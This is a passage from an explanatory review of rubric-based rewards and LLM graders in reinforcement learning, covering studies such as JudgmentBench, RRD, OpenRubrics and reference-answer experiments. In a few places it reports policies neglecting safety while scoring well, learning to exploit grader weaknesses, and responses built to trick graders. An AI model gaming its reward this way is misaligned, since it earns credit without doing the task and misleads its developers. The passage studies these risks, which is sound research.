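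Checklists may help more when a grader compares two responses than when it rates one. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) tested eight graders with six kinds of checklist and with none. When the graders chose between two responses, six of the eight were least accurate without a checklist. When they rated single responses from 1 to 5, which is closer to how a reward works, the benefits were inconsistent, and half of the graders agreed least with people when using the basic checklist. Part of the reason may be that people disagreed more about single responses, which limits how closely any grader can match their ratings. Annotators agreed on more than 90% of the pairs, but the correlation between experts' ratings of single responses was only 0.353 on the easier prompts and 0.519 on the harder ones.

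The evidence from essay marking is also unclear. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that language models agreed most with human markers on a collection of essays that needed only one overall score, and less on a collection that needed six separate scores. But the two collections contained different essays, so the gap could come from the essays or from the scoring method.

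### When overall judgement does better

The strongest evidence against rubrics comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers judged work on 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents at three intended levels of quality, following instructions that varied qualities such as depth of analysis, precision and willingness to take a position. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents with a rubric written by legal experts or compared such documents in pairs.

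In the pairwise comparisons, the lawyers preferred the document with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put the two documents in the right order 54.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When the researchers combined the judgements on each task, the rankings from comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended rankings, while those from rubric scores had 0.150. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7. All eight language-model graders in the study also did better with comparisons.

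The instructions to Claude varied depth and nuance, but the rubrics awarded points for particular elements of each task, so they may have measured something else. When the researchers compared two documents on a single criterion, both earned the same points about three quarters of the time. One would expect such frequent ties if experienced lawyers recognise qualities that they can't easily list in advance. The ties could also mean that these rubrics were poor, and a poor rubric can do worse than none.

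The better documents were usually longer, so to test the effect of length, the researchers reversed which document was longer in 300 more pairs and had lawyers judge them. They estimate that about 66% of the advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the comparisons would be at roughly 56%, hardly better than the rubrics. That adjustment would be too large if a longer legal analysis is often better because it covers more. The researchers also did not test the rubric scores the same way.

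The study compared rubrics with choices between two documents, not with ratings of single documents from 1 to 10, so it is better evidence for comparison than for the overall scores that Gunjal and colleagues used as a baseline. Reinforcement learning can also use comparisons, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2, but they require many calls to the grader. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses takes 120 calls, as many as judging 7.5 criteria separately for each response. Yang and colleagues did not train a policy, so they did not test whether the lawyers' preferences would produce a better one.

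Rubric scores also did not reflect differences between lesson materials. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), expert teachers described clear differences between AI systems that design learning activities. A language-model grader with two rubrics found a gap of less than 7% of the scale, and on several criteria every system scored near the maximum. The teachers' own numerical ratings were also inconclusive, so a better grader would probably not have solved the problem.

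Graders can also apply criteria more strictly than experts do. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares graders with three experts on each of 100 samples. When the experts found a criterion unmet, the graders agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they were less likely than the experts to accept partial fulfilment. On overall preference, the best grader matched the experts' majority in 75.3% of cases, so overall judgement is imperfect but still useful, even in specialised work.

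### Inspection

Rubrics are most clearly useful for finding out what went wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini-3-Flash on 100 chatbot conversations and found that it recognised 70% of the responses labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. An overall score would have hidden this difference. They also used failed criteria to rewrite the instructions of an agent that reviews scientific papers. One revision raised the agent's score from 0.47 to 0.85, though the score came from the same rubric that had guided the revision.

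Separate verdicts helped even in the study where rubrics did badly. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave better documents more points for positive criteria, then cancelled the advantage with deductions. Removing the deductions brought its ranking much closer to the intended one. They could diagnose this only because the grader had recorded points for each criterion, a record that a lawyer's choice between two documents doesn't provide.

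Implicit aggregation also leaves no record of the verdict on each criterion. A developer who trains with it could ask for separate verdicts on a sample of responses, but these would come from a new judgement and might not match the judgement that set the reward.

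## How are the right criteria chosen, and how is a wrong choice found?

Checking whether a response recommends about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate is easy because whoever wrote that criterion had already worked out the right dose and decided that it mattered. A rubric shifts most of this work from the grader, which would otherwise have to judge the quality of each response, to the rubric's author, who does it once for each prompt. Most authors do it before seeing what the policy will write. If they choose the wrong criteria, even a grader that applies them without error will repeat the mistake on every response.

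### What the author decides

One HealthBench user writes that she is in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit, and asks what to do if there are complications. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compares two rubrics for this question. Physicians wrote one, with 14 criteria. Qwen3-14B, an open model, wrote the other, with ten, from the prompt alone. Both have faults that help explain the decisions a rubric's author has to make.

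A rubric's author first decides what is relevant, and a common error is to require one particular solution when others would also work. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) have an AI agent read a software project and write criteria for judging proposed changes to its code. They tell the agent to write only criteria that any correct change could meet. Even so, among changes that passed the tests, those that resembled the developers' own solution scored higher, and the difference was largest on criteria about which files to edit.

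A rubric can also omit relevant qualities. Qwen's rubric gives points for recommending a transfer and for listing danger signs. Unlike the physicians' rubric, it gives none for working with the staff while waiting for transport or for explaining what to do about a particular complication.

The physicians also had to choose how to weight the criteria. They give 9 points for stressing that time is critical, but only 7 for explaining what to do if the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby. A doctor could defend weighting either one more heavily.

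Each criterion should also contain only one requirement. The physicians' criterion on heavy bleeding contains three: massaging the uterus, applying cold packs and offering salty water. If a response mentions only the massage, a grader limited to yes or no must give it all 7 points or none, and two careful graders could easily choose differently.

Overlapping criteria count the same merit more than once. A response that tells the woman to call for help and arrange transport with the staff can earn 10 points under one of the physicians' criteria and 8 under another, and it avoids a 10-point penalty under a third. The advice can therefore make a difference of 28 points, although no single criterion has a weight above 10. Getting to a hospital may well deserve that much, but nobody would know the total from reading the weights. Two other criteria seem to contradict each other. One gives 7 points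 for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour to progress, and another deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

Finally, the author has to word each criterion so that marking it "met" moves the score in the intended direction. All five criteria with negative weights in Qwen's rubric describe good behaviour. For example, a response that does not downplay the urgency of complications loses 4 points. The positive weights add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17. If a grader applies the criteria literally, a response that meets all ten scores 0, a blank response scores −1, and a response that gives all the recommended advice but also commits every fault scores a perfect 1.

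Inverted wording of this kind could explain another of Dhole's results. Physician-written responses scored an average of 0.366 with the physicians' rubrics but −0.035 with rubrics that Qwen wrote from prompts alone.

A careful reader can find compound criteria, overlaps and inverted wording without knowing much medicine. Irrelevant criteria, missing criteria and wrong weights are harder to find, because a list with these errors can still look orderly.

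### Experts, and models that see only the prompt

Writing criteria by hand takes a lot of skilled work. OpenAI needed 262 physicians to write the criteria for HealthBench. Chen and colleagues consider human expertise the gold standard for rubric quality but too expensive for routine use. They also describe a compromise in which a model drafts a rubric, experts correct it once, and language models then grade with it.

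The easiest method is to give a language model the prompt and ask for criteria. The model has to predict what will separate good responses from bad ones without having seen any. Dhole found that rubrics written this way were broadly sensible but often generic. A vague question in the prompt can contribute to this, because it gives the model little to work with. For this reason, Chen and colleagues describe QUBRIC, which revises the question and the rubric together.

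A generic rubric can be worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested how often two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, picked the better of two responses with different kinds of rubric. They used 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and PPE, a set of about 10,200 pairs with human preferences. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which the next part explains. Figures are percentages of correct choices:

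| Source of the rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Prompt and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Splitting and filtering | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by almost 13 points. Accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points in all four columns of results, so the drop was not limited to one model or one test.

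On JudgeBench, both models scored below chance with these rubrics. The rubrics may have favoured the wrong response, but ties could also explain the result. Under Shen and colleagues' definition, a grader prefers one response only if the criteria that response meets add up to more than those the other meets. If both responses meet the same broad criteria, they tie, and a test that credits only correct choices would count the tie as a failure. Dhole also found many ties with broad criteria, because good and bad responses both met them.

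Other results suggest that the way a grader uses the rubric matters. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite choose between responses, either directly or with rubrics from GPT-4.1 Mini. With rubrics, its average over ten tests rose from 64.9% to 71.3%, although its score on ordinary chat fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. The grader read the rubric before picking a response, so it could still choose when the criteria didn't favor either one. Gunjal and colleagues' policy also improved when they trained it with rubrics written without a reference answer. A rubric written from the prompt alone is therefore risky but not always harmful.

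### Splitting criteria that most responses meet

Shen and colleagues' method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), uses the fact that a criterion which most responses meet does little to tell them apart. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For the woman in labour, "lists danger signs" might become "names heavy bleeding as a danger sign" and "says that labour without progress is a reason to leave".
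3. The method discards a criterion that favours responses from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. It also discards criteria that largely repeat others.
4. The cycle continues until the method has rejected a set number of proposals, 15 in the main experiments.

On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. A longer list helps only if the new criteria add information, and Shen and colleagues show why with a simplified case. Suppose that there are m criteria with equal weights, that each favours the better response by the same average margin μ, and that the noise in each verdict has variance σ². Suppose also that the noise in any two verdicts has correlation ρ. Then:

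probability of a wrong choice ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

Under this bound, m criteria with correlation ρ are equivalent to m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, seven criteria are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and twenty are equivalent to only 3.0. Adding more criteria could not raise this above 3.3.

RRD therefore also gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to agree. It sets the weights in proportion to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and 1 is a column of ones. For example, if two criteria correlate at 0.8 and a third is unrelated to both, each of the first two gets a weight of about 0.75 for every 1 that the third gets. The pair then counts for about 1.5 instead of 2, which reduces the kind of double counting found in the physicians' rubric. But the formula ignores importance, so a criterion about a dangerous fault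 gets no extra weight for the danger. Shen and colleagues recommend these weights for open-ended tasks in which no single criterion dominates.

For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, most of the improvement over rubrics written from the prompt alone came from basing the rubrics on sample responses. But in the other three columns of the table, rubrics based on sample responses still did slightly worse than no rubric, and only the full method did better.

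The choice of sample responses also made a large difference. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o reached 62.3% when the samples came only from GPT-4o and 72.4% when they came only from Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o benefits from seeing a different style of reasoning. Gemini may also have solved more of these problems, so that the rubric was based on more correct answers. In that case, part of the gain attributed to better rubric writing would have come from a stronger model's knowledge.

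Training also revealed a possible gap in the simpler rubrics. Shen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with rubrics based on sample responses, then tested it on BiGGen Bench, a collection of open-ended tasks with criteria for each prompt. Its overall score hardly changed, from 67.0% to 66.9%, but its safety score fell from 70.1% to 61.0%. The safety score was 70.8% when a grader's direct preferences were the reward, and 70.9% with RRD. Qwen3-4B's safety score fell less with the simpler rubrics, from 75.9% to 71.1%. Perhaps those rubrics seldom mentioned safety, so the policies could earn points while neglecting it.

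### Learning criteria from preferences

RRD needs sample responses but no record of which ones people prefer, while OpenRubrics starts from such records. One of its prompts is to make the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you" negative. The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you".

Liu and colleagues show a language model the prompt, both responses and the preference, and ask it for two kinds of criteria. Hard rules state what the prompt explicitly demands, in this case a negative sentence. Principles describe more general qualities that explain the preference. Here the model wrote that a response should keep the sentence's structure and key components, which separates the two responses well. Its other principle, that a response should preserve the original meaning while negating it, is muddled because negating the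 sentence reverses its meaning.

The researchers then give the rubric back to the same model, ask which response is better, and keep the rubric only if the answer matches the recorded preference. They use the rubrics that pass to train one model to write a rubric from a prompt alone and another to choose between responses using the rubric. The first model can therefore write rubrics during policy training without being given any responses.

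In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a rubric writer and a grader to work together. Their system, Rubric-ARM, first trains both models to imitate existing examples. The rubric writer then produces criteria from the prompt, and the grader uses them to choose between two responses. The reward is 1 if the choice matches the recorded preference and 0 otherwise. The researchers alternate between training the grader and training the rubric writer, keeping the other model fixed each time. They start with the grader because the rubric writer's training signal is noisier, varying with both the rubric it tries and the grader's mistakes.

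With 8-billion-parameter models, Rubric-ARM chose correctly 74.8% of the time on average across ten tests, and the OpenRubrics pair 70.1%. Qwen3-8B without this training reached 58.9% when it wrote its own rubrics and judged with them. Learning from preferences clearly helps a small model predict them. Because the rubric writer isn't shown the responses, it can't name the winner and has to learn something general about what wins.

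### Overall judgement returns as the test

Both of these methods use overall judgements to decide which criteria are good, although developers adopted rubrics partly to avoid relying on such judgements. In Rubric-ARM, even a sensible criterion earns the rubric writer credit only if it leads the grader to the recorded choice. If people tended to prefer longer responses, the system could reward criteria that favour length, even if they were worded as demands for thoroughness.

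For its scientific and medical prompts, OpenRubrics took preferences from reward models rather than people. Liu and colleagues had two existing reward models rank several responses, then took the best and the worst. They kept a rubric if it agreed with the reward models' ranking, although rubrics are supposed to improve on reward models.

This circularity matters most when the recorded preference is wrong. Suppose that, on the bicarbonate question, a rater without medical training prefers a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose. A rubric that requires the right dose would lead the grader to choose the other response. The filter would then discard the rubric because the grader's choice didn't match the rater's, even though the rubric had exposed the rater's error.

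Preferences still have some use as a test despite this circularity. A rubric writer trained on thousands of prompts learns mainly the patterns that recur, so one careless rater has little influence. Errors that many raters share are more dangerous, because the system can't distinguish them from good judgement.

Agreement with a preference can also make a rubric look better than it is. A grader that ignored the rubric and guessed would still match the recorded preference on half the pairs. Kawabata and Sugawara's *C2* (2026) uses a stricter test, which measures whether a rubric moves a reward model towards or away from the preferred response. It then uses examples of helpful and misleading rubrics to train a rubric writer and a grader that assesses the rubric first and follows it only if it seems helpful. The test isolates the rubric's effect, but the recorded preference still defines what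 counts as helpful.

RRD does not use recorded preferences, but one of its filters assumes that the stronger model's responses are better. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can be wrong for tasks where people may prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and they recommend turning off or replacing the filter for those tasks.

Teachers have the same difficulty. Sadler (2009) writes in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that there is no objective, independent way to validate a teacher's judgement of a student's work. If so, a rubric for essays can only be compared with other judgements.

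In software, the choice of criteria can be partly checked, because tests can show whether a code change works. Gerek and colleagues scored 7,291 changes with rubrics and compared the scores with test results. In tasks with both passing and failing changes, the rubric scored the passing change higher in about 83% of pairs, counting a tie as half. The researchers had used test results to refine their instructions for writing rubrics, but the figure was about 84% on tasks not used for that refinement.

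Examining the remaining disagreements individually can reveal a wrong criterion. When Gerek and colleagues did this, they found that some disagreements came from mistaken criteria and others from mistaken verdicts. In some cases the grader had missed a defect that stopped the code from running. In others the test was wrong because it didn't match the task. An outside check can therefore point to the cases worth reading, but someone still has to read them to decide whether the rubric or the check is wrong.

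### Can anyone finish the list in advance?

Sadler's main argument is that careless authors are only part of the problem. He distinguishes the quality of a work as a whole from its separate qualities, such as clarity or use of evidence. Even if markers made no errors, he argues, adding up marks for separate qualities would often produce a different grade from an overall judgement, because a fixed list often misses special characteristics of a work that a good marker would recognise.

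A response to the woman in labour, for example, might suggest that she ask the staff now which complications they can treat on site. That seems useful, but it would earn no points under the physicians' 14 criteria. The physicians could add a criterion for it, but another response might have a different merit they hadn't thought of. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers recognised better documents more often by comparing them than by using rubrics. This result fits Sadler's argument, though poor rubrics could also explain it.

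Sadler limits his claim to open-ended work. He excludes some technical tasks for which a short list of criteria can cover everything that matters. If students design a method for solving a class of problems, for example, a marker may need to know only whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases. Some of his objections also don't apply when a marker forms an overall judgement from the separate marks instead of adding them, much as a grader does in implicit aggregation. He also admits that comparing the two approaches assumes a "true" grade, which is open to question.

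A second argument comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), in which Shankar and colleagues observed people changing their grading criteria as they saw more of a model's outputs. They call this criteria drift, and compare it to teachers updating a rubric when they notice common errors in students' assignments. People need criteria to grade, but they also discover some of them along the way. A change to the model may therefore require people to reconsider their criteria. This is a constant problem in reinforcement learning, because each update changes the model.

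Drift does not always improve the criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that criteria changed when people reviewed outputs, and some earlier themes became less common. Seeing specific outputs may have narrowed people's attention, so the study raises the question of how much of the change was genuine and how much was a reaction to those outputs. Shen and colleagues raise a similar concern about RRD, which can split criteria so finely that they describe accidental features of the sample responses. Reading a few responses may therefore help a rubric writer notice what matters, but it may also lead the writer to give too much importance to whatever distinguishes those responses.

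One reply to both arguments is that a rubric used for training only has to rank the responses that actually occur, not describe quality completely. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a missing criterion makes no difference if all of them would meet it or none would. For example, the rubric doesn't need a criterion against answering the woman in labour in verse if the policy never does so. When responses do differ on a missing criterion, the ranking can still be right if the better response also scores higher on the listed criteria.

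This reply considerably weakens the demand for a complete list, but it has two limits. First, the merits Sadler has in mind are likely to appear in unusual responses, which may be the best ones in a group. If the rubric ranks such a response below a conventional one, training discourages it. Second, the responses change as the policy learns to write whatever scores well, so an omission that was harmless at the start can become important later. Some developers therefore update their criteria during training.

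### How much rubrics differ between authors

Dhole's comparison of Qwen3-14B with physicians suggests that competent authors often write different rubrics for the same prompt, which is evidence against there being one right list for each prompt. Qwen wrote its rubrics from the prompts alone. On a measure of similarity between criteria, 56% of each side's criteria had no adequate match in the other's rubrics. These figures depend on how close a match has to be. With a looser threshold, only 9% of Qwen's criteria lacked a match.

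Dhole's own method, RubricRAG, finds similar prompts and shows the model the physicians' rubrics for them. This reduced the share of missed criteria to 41%, but it also increased the share of overly similar pairs of criteria within a rubric from 13% to 17%.

The differences also affected the scores. A single grader scored the same physician-written responses with both kinds of rubric. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 when Qwen had only the prompt and 0.55 with the best version of RubricRAG. A stronger model might come closer to the physicians. The study did not compare separate rubrics from different physicians, so it is unclear how closely two physicians would agree.

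Authors can also write different criteria because they care about different things. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* collected criteria from domain experts, lay users and a language model. It recommends asking lay users about clarity, readability, format and tone, and notes that they put less emphasis on technical correctness. Both groups' priorities have merit, because a patient may need an explanation she can follow as much as a doctor needs the correct dose. The choice of who writes the criteria therefore partly determines which of these needs the reward will reflect.

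Gerek and colleagues point out that their agent may include different requirements when it writes separate rubrics for the same software task, so they compare rankings rather than raw scores when the rubrics differ.

Such differences matter less in GRPO, because all the responses in a group share a rubric, and a stricter rubric that lowered every score equally would not change the update. Dhole's correlations don't show how often a different rubric would change the ranking within a group, because they compare scores across many prompts.

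A developer could look for errors by generating several rubrics for a prompt and checking whether they rank the same responses differently. If they do, the choice of criteria matters for that prompt, and an expert should review it. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the criteria are right, because a model that omits an important criterion from one rubric may omit it from all of them.

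## Should a criterion contain the correct answer?

Two rubric writers who agree that the dose of sodium bicarbonate matters can still write different criteria about it. One might write a reference-based criterion, such as "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours", which contains the correct content, so the grader only has to look for it. The other might write a reference-free criterion, such as "the dosage advice is accurate", which names a quality and leaves the grader to work out whether the response has it.

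### Four arrangements

Whether a criterion contains the answer is a separate matter from whether its author had a reference answer, and from whether the grader has one. People often confuse the resulting arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the grader must know | What it only has to find | Where a mistake enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-free criterion: "the dosage advice is accurate" | The right dose for this patient | The dose in the response | The grader's own knowledge |
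| Reference-based criterion: "recommends about 150 mEq" | What counts as "about" | Whether the response recommends that dose | The answer that the author put in the criterion |
| Rubric written from a reference answer that the grader never sees | Anything the criteria leave unstated | Anything the criteria state | The reference answer, or the author's use of it |
| Grader shown the whole reference answer | Which differences from the reference matter | Where the response and the reference differ | The reference answer, or the grader's comparison |

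The arrangements can overlap. GPT-4o wrote the bicarbonate rubric from a worked solution, and most of the rubric's criteria restate figures or reasons from that solution. Those criteria are therefore reference-based, and a grader can apply them without seeing the solution.

But a rubric written from a reference answer can also contain much that the reference doesn't. In an example from Gunjal and colleagues, the question is whether boric acid is more soluble in ethanol or in benzene, and the reference answer is one sentence saying ethanol. OpenAI's o3-mini turned this into seven criteria, only one of which restates the reference. Another adds the explanation that ethanol is polar and benzene is not. A third requires an analysis of the relevant chemical properties but doesn't name them, so the grader has to know which ones matter. o3-mini could have made a mistake in any of these additions,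 even though the reference answer was correct.

### The HealthBench experiment

The earlier comparison by Gunjal and colleagues on 1,000 HealthBench prompts included both rubrics and reference answers. Its full results were:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no grader | 20.4% |
| Overall score | 23.9% |
| Overall score from a grader shown a reference answer | 31.7% |
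| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

This experiment doesn't compare reference-based criteria with reference-free ones. The two model-written rubrics differ in whether the model writing them had a reference answer, and a model without one can still include a dose from memory in a criterion.

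Several of the differences are also too small to interpret. The researchers say that even their weakest rubric version "significantly surpasses" the overall score with a reference, but the gap is 0.3 points and they give no error bars. If scores on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 1,000 prompts would have a standard error of about 1 point, before counting variation between training runs. In another experiment, a policy trained with o3-mini's rubrics, again written from reference answers, scored 37.2%, which is 1.3 points above the 35.9% in the table. That gap is larger than the 1.1 points between the model's rubrics and the physicians', so the comparison can't show whether the model or the physicians wrote better rubrics.

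The 3.9-point advantage of writing rubrics from a reference answer is more credible. Gunjal and colleagues also had six models write rubrics without references, and the policies trained on those rubrics scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, all below the 35.9% achieved with references. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the policy trained on GPT-4o's reference-free rubrics came within 1.7 points.

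One of those six authors was Qwen-7B-Instruct, a small model unlikely to know more medicine than the grader, GPT-4o-mini. A policy trained with its rubrics scored 31.9%, eight points more than one trained with plain overall scores. Correct facts in the rubrics probably explain little of that gain, but it could come from practice in covering many separate points.

### Graders that don't know the answer

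*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how much a grader depends on having the answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with unambiguous answers, spending about an hour on each question and its solution. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the existing MT-Bench test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked the responses correct or incorrect. Five of the models then graded the same responses with different references.

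The table shows how well GPT-4o's verdicts on single responses agreed with those of the annotators. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce:

| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Human-written answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

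Without a reference, GPT-4o was poor at grading answers to questions that it couldn't answer itself. Its own answers to those questions didn't help, since they were wrong. This is a particular problem when the policy and the grader are the same network, as in DeepSeek's training. The grader will then tend to lack the correct answers to the questions that the policy gets wrong, unless something else supplies them.

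A good reference can make up for a smaller grading model. With human-written answers, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.54 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.56 on the others, both higher than GPT-4o's figures without a reference. Model-written references also helped. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders' average kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's human-verified answers, and 0.69 with human-written references.

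These figures probably overstate the benefit for ordinary prompts. The financial experts had the reference solutions in front of them when they marked responses, so they agreed with the graders partly because both used the same answer key. Krumdick and colleagues also chose questions with clear answers and left out the open-ended parts of MT-Bench, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii.

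A more recent study, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), found the same pattern using balanced accuracy, which averages a grader's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers, so guessing scores 0.5. A grader scored 0.919 when given a reference answer, 0.852 when given relevant background knowledge instead, and 0.645 when given neither. According to the study, part of the reference's advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference, so it is easy to accept.

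A reference answer may add little when the criteria are detailed. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, graders judged 875 criteria with and without an expert's reference answer. Graders that gave only a verdict did at least as well with the reference as without it. Graders that had the reference and were also asked to reason step by step did worse than graders that had no reference and gave only a verdict.

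### What to show the grader and hide from the policy

A developer who has the correct answer can't add it to the training prompt, because the policy would learn to copy it. Several systems therefore give the grader, or the rubric's author, material that the policy never receives. They differ in how much of it the grader receives.

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to write questions about roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents, with five to ten weighted criteria per question. During training, the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives only the question. The grader, GPT-OSS-20B, also receives the response, the rubric and the source passage, like "an examiner with an answer key". This helps with a criterion that doesn't state its own answer, such as "describes the main limitation of the method", because the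 grader can look up the limitation in the passage.

The trained policy earned 71.7% of the available points on held-out questions, but those questions and their rubrics came from the same process as the training data. The policy also improved over the original model on four reasoning tests unrelated to the documents, which is better evidence. Bhattarai and colleagues expect the policy to learn habits such as precision and step-by-step justification rather than the facts in the passages. This is plausible because the policy never sees a passage and can learn a fact only if it happens to write it.

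The method can still use a false criterion, because its automatic checks only make sure that each rubric has enough criteria and no missing fields. The system also shortens passages that are too long for the grader. If it cuts the relevant part, the grader has to rely on the criterion and its own knowledge.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, show the grader much less. They train a model to answer questions about images, using about 50,000 examples with an average of seven criteria each. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the criteria from the image, the question and a reference response. The grader judges each criterion from its text and the policy's response, without the image. For a bar chart, a criterion might be "states that sales in 2019 were 42 million", which the grader can check by reading the response. A separate grader compares the final answer with the reference answer,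 and the reward combines the two results.

The grader can't see the image, so Gemini's criteria have to contain everything the grader needs. If the policy invents a detail, such as a sales figure for a year that isn't on the chart, the grader can catch it only if a criterion covers it. The grader couldn't reliably judge a general criterion such as "mentions nothing that is absent from the image".

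One reason to withhold material is that a grader can confuse what it knows with what the response contains. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, designed their system at the Chinese company Huawei to prevent this. It also trains a model that answers questions about images, and it handles a criterion in one of two ways:

- If a program can check the criterion, a language model first extracts the relevant value from the response, without seeing the image or the correct value. A program then compares the two. For a photograph of a clock, the model might extract "3:45" from the response and the program would compare it with the correct time.
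- If the criterion requires judgement, a language model sees the response and a written reference, but not the image. It gives no credit, half credit or full credit.

About 61% of the criteria were of the kind that a program can check.

To test the precautions, Yu and colleagues built 1,000 faulty responses and measured how often the grader gave undeserved credit. With the precautions, the grader gave undeserved credit 11.5% of the time to responses that worked through a problem without giving a final answer. This rate rose to 14.1% when the grader could see the image, and to 15.7% when the system hid nothing. For responses designed to trick the grader, hiding nothing raised the rate from 18.0% to 22.4%. Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed, so a test that used only those would not have revealed the problem.

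These differences are modest, but in training a policy can learn to exploit a weakness repeatedly. The whole system raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer, depending on the training data. The researchers picked each run's best checkpoint by its scores on those same benchmarks, which makes these small gains less certain.

### What a reference can get wrong

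When a criterion contains a wrong answer, the grader still marks responses against it. Suppose the only criterion for the bicarbonate question wrongly required the full 780 mEq. If all 16 responses in a group recommended 150 mEq, all would fail and the policy would learn nothing. But if one recommended 780 mEq, only that response would pass. GRPO would give it an advantage of about 3.87 and each of the others about −0.26, so the update would strongly favour the only dangerous response.

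Independent mistakes by the grader do less damage. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the score on each criterion has independent noise with variance τ², the noise in the reward has variance τ² / M, where:

M = W² / Σwⱼ²

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and W is the total weight. For the six positive criteria of the bicarbonate rubric, M is 22² / 88, or 5.5, so the variance falls to less than a fifth. A mistake in the reference answer doesn't average out like this, because it can affect several criteria at once. If the formula in the worked solution were wrong, the criterion for applying it and the one for showing the calculation would both be wrong, and together they account for 8 of the 22 points.

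A wrong value in a criterion can do more damage when the rules for combining verdicts are strict. In Yu and colleagues' system, a response that clearly fails one essential criterion gets a reward of zero, so a correct response would get zero if that criterion contained a wrong value.

Wrong references are not rare. When Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for their MT-Bench questions, 15 were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. They also tested references they had deliberately made wrong without changing their style. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the graders' average kappa was 0.21 with these references and 0.46 with no reference. Sometimes a grader detected the mistake and still marked a correct response as correct, which helps when the task is to judge correctness. But if the criterion is the mistaken "recommends 780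 mEq", a grader that accepts 150 mEq is misapplying it, and the rubric's fault won't show in the recorded verdicts.

A reference can also lead a grader to penalise good responses that differ from it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it gives one of many. In a test on 310 summaries, the grader marked more correct sentences as errors when it had a reference. However, the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods, so the evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. Gerek and colleagues' software rubrics similarly favoured working code that resembled the developers' own.

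A strict grader can reject acceptable answers even when a question has an official answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a grader with human raters, who had the official answers, on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The grader rejected 15% of the answers that the raters accepted, but accepted only about 3% of those they rejected. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were factually consistent but lacked detail. These results show that the grader was strict, but not that a reference answer made it strict.

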